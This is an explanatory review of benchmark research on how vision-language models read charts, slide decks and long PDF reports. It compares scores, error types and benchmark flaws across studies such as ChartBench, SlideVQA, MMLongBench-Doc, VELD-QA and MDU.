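*ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) separates charts with printed values from charts without them. It uses ChartBench, a collection of 3,800 chart questions, nearly all with numeric answers. The next table combines two of the *ChartAgent* results with breakdowns from CharXiv and ChartMuseum, all for models from 2024 or 2025.

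| What the question needs | Model and benchmark | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a printed value | GPT-4o, ChartBench | 94.3 | – |
| Estimating a value from an axis | GPT-4o, ChartBench | 36.2 | – |
| Comparing shapes, sizes or trends | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChartMuseum | 53.3 | 98.2 |
| Counting the labeled ticks on the axes | GPT-4o, CharXiv | 59.8 | 92.9 |
| Giving a number that may not be on the chart | GPT-4o, CharXiv | 34.5 | 83.4 |

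GPT-4o scored 58 points lower when it had to estimate values from a chart than when the values were printed on it. Without printed values, it scored 75% on charts with a single line and 73% on simple vertical bars, but only 12% on stacked vertical bars.

Part of the reason is that the value of a segment in a stacked bar is the difference between its top and bottom edges. If a segment runs from 40 to 50 on the axis and the model reads the top edge as 51, it will report 11 instead of 10. That is an error of 10%, which gets no credit under the 5% rule. The same misreading on a plain bar of height 50 is an error of 2% and gets full credit.

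Tang and colleagues generated charts without text and asked, for example, which of several histograms had a long tail to the left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms rose from four to nine, while people's accuracy hardly changed. Extended thinking improved the same model's score on ChartMuseum as a whole by only 1.4 points. On text questions, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored close to 88%.

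**Counting.** Of the 24 models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, 20 scored below 10% on counting axis labels. GPT-4o got 5.4% by guessing without the chart. Models did much better on CharXiv's simpler counting questions, where GPT-4o scored 85.5 and people 93.4. Large counts are still a problem for current models. On HumanSightBench's counting questions, which use pictures rather than charts, GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% in three tries. One question asks how many rings share a color. The answer is 106, and an earlier run of the model gave 56, 78 and 121.

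**Calculating.** On CharXiv, GPT-4o scored 47.8 when the answer was a number printed on the chart and 34.5 when the number might not be printed there. People scored about the same on both. Masry and colleagues found that closed models mostly went wrong in reading values from the chart. A calculation needs several values, so the model has more chances to misread one. Poor arithmetic is not the main cause of the lower scores for closed models. On questions that were not purely textual, Tang and colleagues found that misunderstood questions, misread text and bad arithmetic together appeared in only 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors and 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

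### Several charts in one image

Reports and papers often place several charts side by side. In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) tested how this affects models' accuracy. They asked nine models 365 questions that a reader can answer from one chart, once with only the relevant chart and once with that chart and its companions merged into a single image. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 26.9 to 37.0 points lower with the merged image.

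Difficulty in finding the right chart explains only part of this drop. Efat and colleagues changed phrases such as "the first chart" to "the chart", which may have made some questions ambiguous when the image contained several charts. Merging charts also leaves fewer pixels for each one if the service shrinks the image. But someone who uploads a page of charts and asks a vague question about one of them will run into the same problems. Cropping the page to the relevant chart should avoid much of the loss, since that recreates the easier version of the test.

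CharXiv shows a smaller effect, perhaps because its questions state which panel they are about. On figures with six or more panels, accuracy on descriptive questions was 10% to 30% lower for closed models and 30% to 50% lower for open-weight ones. CharXiv found no clear relation between the number of panels and accuracy on reasoning questions.

Efat and colleagues also built their own benchmark, PolyChartQA, from 534 multi-chart figures in computer science papers. People wrote 519 of its questions. GPT-4.1 drafted the others, and a manual check rejected about half of those drafts, leaving 2,175. The models scored as follows when given the question without further guidance.

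| Model | Questions written by people | Questions written by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0 | 86.0 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first on the questions it wrote and last on those written by humans. A model is likely to write questions about things it can already read, so a benchmark made this way will overstate its ability, and the human-written questions are the better guide. On those, the closed models did best on questions about structure, such as colors and labels, and worst on retrieving data values, where they scored 20 to 35 points lower.

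### Cropping, code and measuring tools

Software might help a model that reads charts badly, and the simplest approach is to let the model write a short program to do the calculation. Masry and colleagues tried this with four closed models on ChartQAPro. All four scored higher with code than when they answered immediately, and highest when they reasoned step by step in words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.6 when it answered immediately, 48.1 with code and 55.8 with written reasoning. Code can add up numbers reliably, but the model has to read them from the chart first, and most of the errors arise in that step.

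Srishankar and colleagues at J.P. Morgan gave GPT-4o tools for reading charts. Their system, ChartAgent, first checks whether the chart has printed values. If so, GPT-4o answers directly. Otherwise, it works in up to 15 rounds. In each round, GPT-4o chooses a small task, such as outlining a bar, finding the axis ticks or measuring a pie slice, and runs a program to do it. It then inspects a marked-up copy of the chart and tries again with other settings if the result looks wrong.

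For a bar, the last step is interpolation between two ticks:

value = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values at the two ticks, p₁ and p₂ are their pixel positions, and p is the pixel position of the top of the bar. If the ticks for 40 and 60 are at pixels 300 and 200, a bar with its top at pixel 240 has a value of 52.

On ChartBench charts without printed values, these tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.2% to 60.8%. The gains varied greatly between chart types.

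| Chart without printed values | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with ChartAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 75 | 81 |
| Several lines | 37 | 63 |
| Simple vertical bars | 73 | 88 |
| Stacked vertical bars | 12 | 76 |
| Vertical box plot | 26 | 83 |
| Ring chart | 32 | 94 |
| Stacked 3D bars | 6 | 6 |
| Radar chart, one series | 6 | 6 |

General-purpose image tools, such as cropping and zooming, produced almost none of this improvement. When Srishankar and colleagues gave GPT-4o these tools and the same 15 rounds, it scored only 2.6 points higher than with no tools. On numerical questions about charts without printed values, the difference was one point. Enlarging a chart makes small labels easier to read, but the model must still judge where the top of a bar falls between two ticks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make better use of cropping.

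On ChartX, a second benchmark with a different mix of charts, the measuring tools raised accuracy on charts without printed values only from 39.4% to 44.2%. They also fail when lines overlap, a legend covers the data or an element blends into the background. The researchers checked 30 runs by hand. Half had a tool result that needed correcting, and the system recovered from 70% of those. The extra rounds also take time and money. Even so, on a newly collected set of charts, GPT-4o with these tools scored 10.5 points higher than the newer GPT-5 without them.

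### Where chart answers go wrong

Suppose a page has two line charts without printed values, and the question is "How far did Spain's unemployment rate fall from 2015 to 2019?" The model has to choose the right chart, use the legend to find Spain's line, follow it to both years, read each value off the vertical axis, and subtract.

Most known errors occur before the subtraction. Efat and colleagues examined a third of the human-written questions that every model had answered incorrectly. Choosing the wrong line accounted for 21% to 26% of the errors, misreading a value for 15% to 26%, and using the wrong chart for 15% to 21%. Tang and colleagues examined errors on ChartMuseum and found that picking out the wrong item by its color, shape or pattern contributed to 34% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

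Misreading axes contributed to another 28% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, usually because it matched a bar or point to the wrong label on the horizontal axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made few such mistakes but often chose a poor method. In 16% of its errors, it either tried to work out exact values when it only needed to compare two shapes, or gave up.

Legend errors are probably the hardest to notice. If the model follows Portugal's line instead of Spain's, it reports real, plausible figures from the chart in the right unit and subtracts them correctly. The reader has to check the legend to see the mistake. Using the wrong chart has the same effect when both charts share a scale.

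Small errors in reading an axis are also easy to miss. In an example from Masry and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to use a chart to find the first date on which all cases were linked. It reasoned correctly that unlinked cases must then be zero, but read the date as June 3 instead of June 5. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to catch when the model shows its working, because the reader can redo the calculation.

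Making the model state which chart, legend entry and axis values it used can help. Efat and colleagues tested a three-stage prompt that has the model describe each chart, work out an answer and then check its own reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the human-written questions rose from 65.7 to 71.1, though GPT-4.1 gained less than a point. Readers can also check the description against the image, but it doesn't prove that the model used that evidence. Su and colleagues describe a case where a model answered a question about a table correctly but pointed to the wrong place in the table as its source.

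## Slide decks and long reports

A model that reads single pages well can still fail on a long document, because it also has to find the right page. If it reports last year's revenue instead of this year's, it may have missed the page with the current figure, or found it and read the wrong column. Better search would fix only the first error.

Benchmarks for slide decks and long reports record the evidence pages, which are the pages a reader needs to answer each question. Researchers can therefore separate failures to find the evidence from failures to read it by testing a model on the whole document and then on the evidence pages alone. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost when the model has to find the evidence itself. Most of the remaining errors are failures to read the pages or reason about their content, but some come from faulty reference answers.

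### Questions about slide decks

*SlideVQA* (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023), the standard test of slide decks, uses the first 20 slides of each of 2,619 presentations from SlideShare. Crowd workers wrote 14,484 questions, of which 12,466 are single-hop, meaning that one slide is enough to answer them. The workers made the other 2,018 by editing single-hop questions into multi-hop ones, which require more than one slide. For example, they replaced "North" with "the region with 70% of journals", which the reader has to look up on another slide.

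Questions of both kinds can also be numerical, requiring counting, comparison or arithmetic. One asks for the sum of the album and song sales percentages for the music genre with 9% of total activity. The evidence is on slides 8 and 9, and the answer is 11% + 12% = 23%. One system that Tanaka and colleagues tested chose both slides correctly but answered 68%.

Editing questions in this way takes little work, but it produces some that nobody would ask. Ma, Zang and colleagues report in *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* that it also leaves shortcuts, since some supposedly multi-hop questions can be answered from one slide. The multi-hop scores may therefore be a little too high.

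In 2023, models were already worse at reading slides than at finding the right ones. The best system that Tanaka and colleagues tested identified exactly the right slides for 75.0% of the test questions but gave exactly the right answer to only 33.5%. People scored 97.7% on finding the slides and 89.8% on answering the questions.

More recent results by question type come mainly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model from early 2025. *Lang2Act* (Xiong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a search program to pick the three slides that best matched each question, then gave the model only those. With a plain prompt, the model correctly answered 71.4% of single-hop questions and 52.6% of multi-hop ones. The model's size and age, along with the three-slide limit, make these figures a poor guide to what current models can do with a whole deck.

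The drop is about what one would expect if a multi-hop question were two single-hop questions in a row. A model that gets each step right 71% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right 51% of the time. The table compares this baseline with three more complex systems that use the same model.

| System using Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, three slides | 71.4 | 52.6 | 66.6 |
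| Lang2Act, three slides, extra training | 83.6 | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| ViDoRAG, ten slides from a pool of all decks | 72.2 | 39.9 | 63.9 |
| VISOR, repeated searches of the same pool, extra training | 78.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 |

The last two rows come from *VISOR* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which mixed the slides from all the decks together, so each system had to search the whole collection. ViDoRAG retrieved all the evidence for 91.3% of questions and VISOR for 84.2%, yet VISOR answered more questions correctly. This is partly because VISOR's model had extra training on SlideVQA questions. VISOR also retrieved only 2.3 slides per question on average, so its model had fewer irrelevant slides to deal with. Even with exactly the right slides for 500 questions, the model without this extra training answered only 67.0% correctly.

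Larger models do better, though the published scores do not cover the latest generation. *SlideAgent* (Jin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.4 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 77.0 for GPT-4o. On questions with numerical answers, the same models scored 78.3, 74.3 and 72.1. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because Jin and colleagues matched numbers exactly and gave partial credit for overlapping words, while the other two studies used model judges. Their score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 79.5, 13 points higher than Xiong and colleagues' score for the same model.

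Training on long reports does not necessarily help with slides. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (Veselka, 2026) reports that after further training on long documents, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 2.1 points higher on long reports, but its SlideVQA score fell from about 77 to 69.7.

### Reading a deck in levels

Slides are often cluttered, and a model given a whole slide can miss details. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a model miscounted the segments of a chart on a busy slide but counted them correctly when given only the cropped chart. Their system, SlideAgent, is meant to avoid such mistakes by writing notes on a deck at three levels before it receives a question.

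The system starts by summarizing the deck from its first three slides. It then writes notes on each slide in order, using the summary and the previous slide's notes, and afterwards revises the summary. Finally, layout software locates the text blocks, charts and other elements on each slide, and the model describes each element's purpose.

SlideAgent first selects the levels needed to answer a question. A question about a presentation's theme needs only the summary, while a question about the revenue on slide 7 needs the notes on slides and elements. The system searches the notes for relevant material and answers separately at each selected level. If the answers disagree, the model looks at the retrieved slides again and combines the reasoning into a final answer.

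This raised GPT-4o's SlideVQA score from 77.0 to 84.9 and its score on numerical answers from 72.1 to 80.4. InternVL3-8B, a small open-weight model, improved from 63.0 to 72.7 overall. However, ViDoRAG, an existing search method, raised GPT-4o's overall score to 81.1, about half of the same gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, scored 83.8 without such help, so switching to it from GPT-4o would have given almost as large a gain with a much simpler setup.

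### Layout, damaged slides and slide order

SlideVQA's questions are mostly about facts. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) tests other aspects of slide understanding, because developers increasingly use VLMs to judge presentations made by other AI systems. The researchers, who work on PowerPoint at Microsoft, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on 100 decks with 1,948 slides.

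**Extracting elements.** The models had to list every text box, shape, line, image and table on a slide, with its position, size and style. The researchers scored each list against the original PowerPoint file using F1, which penalizes both missed and invented elements and has a maximum of 1. The best model, o3, scored 0.72 for finding the elements and 0.78 for their text. GPT-5 was close behind, while GPT-4o scored 0.44 and 0.63. Positions were much less accurate. Even for o3, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes averaged only 45% of the area they covered together. No model named the right font more than 42% of the time.

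**Noticing controlled changes.** The researchers damaged 234 slides in steps, by moving elements, changing the style or corrupting the text, and asked the models to rate the slides' quality. On a five-point scale, the ratings rarely improved as the damage grew. For text, this was partly because the ratings hardly changed. The correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the severity of the damage was only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to about 0.75 on a 100-point scale, but the ratings then improved more often as the damage grew. The models disagreed most about damaged text, so a rating of a slide's wording depends heavily on which model gives it.

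**Restoring slide order.** The models received shuffled decks and tried to put the slides back in order. The score was Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

A perfect order scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.12, so the best one put about 56% of pairs of slides in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Some decks have more than one sensible order, so people would not score 1 either, but a result this close to chance is poor. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a model's opinion on whether a presentation flows well deserves little weight.

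### Questions about long reports

MMLongBench-Doc is the best-known benchmark for long documents. Ma and colleagues published it in 2024 with 135 PDFs, including research reports, financial filings, academic papers and brochures. Ten researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates wrote or revised its 1,082 questions. Of these, 494 can be answered from one page, 365 require several pages, and 223 have no answer in the document. To keep only questions that require the document, the team gave each draft question to GPT-4o without its document and removed the 94 it answered correctly.

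The benchmark also labels the kind of evidence each answer needs. The table shows accuracy by kind of evidence for GPT-4o, tested in 2024 with all the pages, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Xiong and colleagues tested with three retrieved pages.

| Evidence | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Lang2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 46.3 | 31.2 | 38.6 |
| Layout | 46.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Table | 50.0 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
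| Chart | 45.3 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Figure | 44.1 | 23.6 | 32.2 |

Charts and figures look surprisingly easy here, given how badly models read charts without printed values. Printed labels partly explain this. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* reports that 231 of the questions marked as chart or figure questions can be answered from the text stored in the PDF, usually because the number is printed as a label. The chart score therefore largely measures how well models read labels. Another 75 questions that aren't marked as chart or figure questions do require looking at the page, such as those asking how many bar charts a report contains.

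The number of pages needed made a clearer difference. GPT-4o answered 54.5% of single-page questions correctly and 41.5% of those that needed several pages.

Overall scores have risen since then. The best of the 19 models on OpenIXCLab's *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard*, the official list, is a closed model from November 2025 with an accuracy of 61.9, compared with 42.8 for GPT-4o in 2024. LLM Stats lists a developer-reported score of 60.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model. In the original study, people scored 65.8 on a sample of 238 questions.

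Errors in the original version lower these scores. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* corrects 106 questions or answers. One original answer gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3% instead of -60.3%, although the allowance had fallen. In another case, the annotator counted 17 entries in a table that has 15, because some entries wrapped onto a second line. Ten questions were about a document that was missing from the collection, because the file with its name contained something else.

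Some of the 106 corrections only clarify a question's wording, but 68, or about 6% of the benchmark, address wrong or incomplete answers, questions wrongly marked as answerable or unanswerable, or the missing document. Veselka separately revised 251 questions and removed 16, using a broader standard that included grammar and unclear wording. The best models are therefore probably several points better than their scores on the original benchmark suggest.

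### From one page to fifty

For the six models whose DocVQA scores they cite, Verma and colleagues also list published scores on MMLongBench-Doc.

| Model | DocVQA | MMLongBench-Doc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96.5 | 57.0 | 39.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 95.1 | 24.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7 | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 | 45.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
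| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0 | 40.1 | 51.9 |

The models' scores span 4.5 points on DocVQA and almost 33 on MMLongBench-Doc, and their ranking changes. InternVL3-78B scores higher than GPT-4o on single pages but 22 points lower on long documents.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Wizwand's *Visual Document Understanding on MMLongBenchDoc*, another collection of published results, also gives 57.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 46.3 for GPT-4o. It attributes the 57.0 to the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly. Alibaba reports 97.1 on DocVQA for that version, so the 96.5 in the table probably belongs to a different one. The 45.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro looks too low, because Gemini trails Qwen3-VL-235B by 12 points here but beat it by 14 on the synthetic reports that Verma and colleagues made. Correcting any of these figures would not change the general pattern.

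The drop reflects more than document length, however. People's scores also fall 32 points, from 98.1 on DocVQA to 65.8 on MMLongBench-Doc. The longer test has harder questions, stricter scoring and more mistakes in its reference answers, which would lower scores even if length caused no trouble. Qwen3-VL-235B scores about 2 points below people on single pages and 9 points below them on long documents.

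Ma and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly by giving three models only the pages that contained the evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 points but still reached only about 40%, and GPT-4o gained about 10 points. These 2024 models had serious problems both finding the relevant pages and reading them.

### Finding the page and reading it

The best evidence on current models comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). Professional annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDFs, divided equally among charts, tables and pages with complex layouts. The chart questions use single-page files. The others use documents that average 102 pages and run up to 1,798.

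VELD-QA is much larger than predecessors such as LongDocURL, from December 2024, which has 2,325 questions about 396 documents that average 86 pages. In LongDocURL, 52.9% of questions need evidence from more than one page, compared with only about 15% of VELD-QA's table and layout questions. VELD-QA therefore mainly tests whether a model can find one page in a long document and read it well. It is also less repetitive. Sourati and colleagues estimate that 3% of its questions closely resemble another question in the same benchmark, compared with 12% for LongDocURL and 29% for MMLongBench-Doc.

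Researchers tested nine models on 1,452 questions in four settings. The models received either no document, every page, only the pages containing the evidence, or the three pages that a search program ranked highest. When given every page, models worked through documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings. A model graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones.

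| Model | No document | Evidence pages | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
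| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

Models could answer 12% to 21% of the questions without the document. Most of these were chart questions, some of which are easy to guess because they offer only two choices. On table questions, no model scored above 4.2% without the document, so memory and guesswork explain very little of the table results.

The strongest models now lose more points from errors in reading the relevant pages than from errors in finding them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points lower when it had to work through the whole document than when it received only the evidence pages. Even with those pages, it was 18.3 points short of a perfect score. More than a quarter of the test questions concern single-page charts, which require no search for the right page. Leaving those questions out would raise the loss from searching to about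 3.6 points, still far less than the loss from reading.

Weaker models have both problems. Meta's open-weight MUSE Glimmer 30B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro when it received the evidence pages, but its score fell by more than 20 points when it had to go through every page. It could work well for users who already know which pages matter, but another model would be a better choice for those who upload a whole report.

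Models answer much less accurately when search misses a page they need. Sourati and colleagues separated the questions on longer documents by whether the top three pages from the search included all the evidence. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored 2 to 4 points lower than with the evidence pages alone when all the evidence was included, and 35 to 39 points lower when at least one evidence page was missing.

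The Gemini 2.5 models, from 2025, behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when all the evidence was among the three pages. In 87% of such errors, the two Gemini models cited the correct page but gave a wrong value from it. The extra pages apparently interfered with reading. A correct page citation from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

### Tables are the weak point

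Questions about tables were the hardest for every model in VELD-QA. Even when models were given the evidence pages, the best score on tables was 76.0%, compared with 88.9% on complex layouts. With three retrieved pages, the nine models averaged 25 to 28 points lower on questions that required comparing or analyzing values than on simple lookups.

The type of document mattered even more. When given the evidence pages, the models averaged 74.3% on tables from academic and scientific documents but 28.9% on tables from financial reports.

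Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the relevant table to the same page images to test whether the difficulty was in reading the tables or reasoning about them. On the same questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5% for financial tables, but by only 5.7 points for academic tables. The model could therefore do much of the reasoning once it had the contents in a usable form.

The typed copy also identified which table to use, and a page of a financial report may contain several. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the right table rather than from reading its cells more accurately. Either way, when a report's figures are also available as a spreadsheet, it is better to attach the relevant sheet than to rely on the PDF alone.

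### Longer documents and smarter search

Giving a model every page avoids the risk that search will miss the right one, but only three of the nine models clearly benefited. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored 2.8 to 4.3 points higher with all the pages than with the three that search ranked highest. The gain was 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones. Five models did worse with all the pages, and GPT-5.5 did about the same.

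Search also gets harder as documents grow. ColPali, a program that compares the question with images of the pages, ranked 88.2% of the evidence pages in its top three for documents of up to 20 pages, but 78.9% for those of 101 to 300 pages. It found 85.2% of these pages when the evidence was on one page and 70.0% when it was spread over several. Overall, ColPali found 82.9% of the evidence pages, while a program that searched only the text found 63.3%.

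More elaborate systems let the model search repeatedly, checking its findings between searches. Sourati and colleagues compared six of these, all using GPT-5.4. The best, SimpleDoc, scored 3.5 points higher than a single search that retrieved three pages, but cost 20 times as much per question. MDocAgent gained 2.2 points at 2.6 times the cost. Two of the six did worse than the single search. The gains came almost entirely from table questions, so these systems make more sense for working through financial statements than for looking up facts in a manual.

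Labeling each page with its number is a simpler aid. Veselka did this during both training and testing, and the score on the corrected version of MMLongBench-Doc rose by 2.8 points. The gain may be smaller for a model that wasn't trained with page numbers.

None of these methods works reliably on very long documents. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about documents that average 297 pages, and nearly three quarters of them need evidence from several pages. The best system scored 44.0%. Two models that could take in a million tokens at once, enough to read each document in a single pass, scored 4 to 7 points lower.

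Users who already know where the answer is can skip the search. In the comparison using GPT-5.4, sending only the evidence pages was cheaper and more accurate than using any of the search systems. Someone who knows that the answer is in the notes to the accounts is therefore better off sending only those pages.

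## Many models and tasks under one protocol

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own prompts, image sizes and scoring rules. In November 2026, Gabburo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running 45 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on the same tests. Their benchmark, MDU, has 23,146 examples covering 13 tasks in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also tested one closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

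### How MDU works

MDU's pages come from PDFs on the public web, and each example uses a different document. About 87% of the examples use a single page, and the rest use two to five. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote most of the instructions and reference answers. Human annotators checked 3,000 of them against the page images. Of all the tasks, questions about figures had the lowest share accepted, 90.8%, so about one in eleven of those examples has a serious error.

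The open-weight models all received the same instructions and the same images, which had at most 2.36 million pixels, or about 156 dots per inch for an A4 page. The models always chose the most likely next token, so chance played little part in their answers. Gemini ran through an online service with a low reasoning setting, which makes its scores slightly less comparable.

In three of the tasks, the model answers questions about running text, tables and figures. The others include transcription, translation, summarization and entity extraction, in which the model lists the names, places, dates and similar items on a page and labels each one. Each task has its own scoring rule, so a 60 on one task doesn't mean the same as a 60 on another.

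Scores on the layout task, in which a model locates elements such as headings and tables, depend heavily on the scoring rule. Gabburo and colleagues found that models scored between 0 and 35 on the overlap between predicted and reference boxes, while the same answers scored between 0 and 61 on the words inside the boxes.

Questions about running text have a similar problem. One asks who chaired a meeting, and the reference answer is a ten-word Italian sentence that ends with the name Stephen John Taylor. Under token recall, a model that answers with only the name is right but scores 30%.

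### The leading models

The best average was 69.0, and only eight of the 45 open-weight models scored above 65. The top two, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, each have 27 billion parameters and beat every larger model in the test. The table gives scores on the three question-answering tasks for these two models and some close competitors.

| Model | Average, 13 tasks | Running text | Tables | Figures |
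|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.1 | 62.2 | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.8 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.3 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.8 | 59.3 | 74.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.2 | 66.6 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.7 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 62.4 |

Qwen3.6-27B ranks first overall, but Qwen3-VL-32B beats it on all three question-answering tasks, by more than five points on tables. Even Qwen3-VL-8B does slightly better than Qwen3.6-27B on running text and tables. Qwen3.6-27B ranks first because of its results on other tasks, such as layout extraction, where it scores 61.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B scores 37.6.

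Gemini's results also vary by task. It came first in translation and in the top five for questions about tables and figures, but 27th in converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format for headings, lists and tables. It may have scored low on running text partly because it gave shorter answers, which the scoring rule can mark down.

### Size, family and the Qwen advantage

Parameter count alone accounts for 41% of the variation in the models' average scores (R² = 0.41), while model family accounts for 85%. The second figure exaggerates the importance of family. Gabburo and colleagues divide the 45 models into 22 families, treating each generation as separate, and 14 of those families contain only one model, whose score the family therefore predicts perfectly. Sorting the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 48% of the variation on average. Family still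 matters more than size after the standard correction for the number of groups, accounting for about 71% of the variation compared with 40% for size.

Within a model family, adding parameters raises scores most among the smallest models. On table questions, Qwen3-VL scores 53.4 with 2 billion parameters, 69.7 with 4 billion, 71.5 with 8 billion and 76.1 with 32 billion. The 235-billion-parameter version scores 76.3, almost no improvement. But it uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so it does less computation per answer than its total size suggests.

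Some of the differences between model families come from how MDU was made. Nine of the ten best open-weight models are Qwen models, and a Qwen model wrote the reference answers. Gabburo and colleagues estimate that Qwen models score 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. They also tested how much of this comes from Qwen models wording their responses like the references. The Qwen advantage averages 8.7 points on tasks scored against the wording of a reference, but only 2.7 points on the two tasks that are not. It is largest, at 16.0 points, for conversion to Markdown, where the same page can be marked up correctly in several ways.

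This is good evidence that style inflates the Qwen scores, though two tasks are too few to show by how much. Gabburo and colleagues also note that the model that wrote the references averaged 67.4, behind both 27-billion-parameter models. That is only mildly reassuring, since the two leaders are closely related and probably phrase their answers similarly.

On MDU, Qwen3.6-27B leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 3.2 points, less than half the estimated advantage that the references give Qwen models. This lead therefore doesn't establish that Qwen3.6-27B is better at reading documents. Comparisons between Qwen models are safer, because they should all benefit from the references to some extent.

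### Similar averages, different abilities

Four of the weakest models in MDU have averages within half a point of one another but very different strengths.

| Model | Average | Transcription | Layout | Entity extraction | Table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 35.5 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 19.4 | 32.3 |
| Granite-Vision-3.3-2B | 35.4 | 52.9 | 41.9 | 19.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 35.3 | 43.9 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 44.9 |
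| dots.ocr | 35.0 | 75.6 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 57.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter dots.ocr, a model built for transcription, has the most uneven results. It scores 75.6 on transcription, close to Qwen3.5-27B's 76.8, but 0.3 on entity extraction. Gabburo and colleagues explain that it responds to every instruction with a description of the page in its own format. It can read the names on a page but does not list and label them when asked.

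Its 57.5 on table questions therefore looks suspiciously high, since GLM-4.1V, a general-purpose model about five times its size, scores 53.4. The scoring may give credit when the right number appears anywhere in the output, in which case copying out the whole table would often earn it. The score is a poor guide for users who want an answer rather than a transcript.

Nanonets-OCR-s, another transcription model, is less extreme. It has the second-best transcription score in the benchmark, 81.8, but scores 19.7 on entity extraction and 32.8 on translation. It would be a reasonable choice for turning scans into text that another model can work on.

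**Correlation between tasks.** Gabburo and colleagues conclude more generally that a model's abilities do not improve together. The average correlation between two tasks across their 45 models is +0.66, which seems to contradict this, since it means that a model that does well on one task usually does well on others. Their argument depends on how the correlation changes after they control for overall quality.

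A partial correlation makes this adjustment. It asks whether models that do better on one task than their general ability would predict also do better than predicted on the other. For tasks A and B and general ability G:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) ÷ √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

Each r is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. For each pair of tasks, Gabburo and colleagues measured a model's general ability as its mean score on the remaining tasks. Controlling for general ability reduced the average correlation between tasks from +0.66 to +0.09.

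Leaving tasks A and B out of G keeps the control from biasing the result below zero. If G included them, the average partial correlation would be about −0.08 even if the tasks had no real trade-offs.

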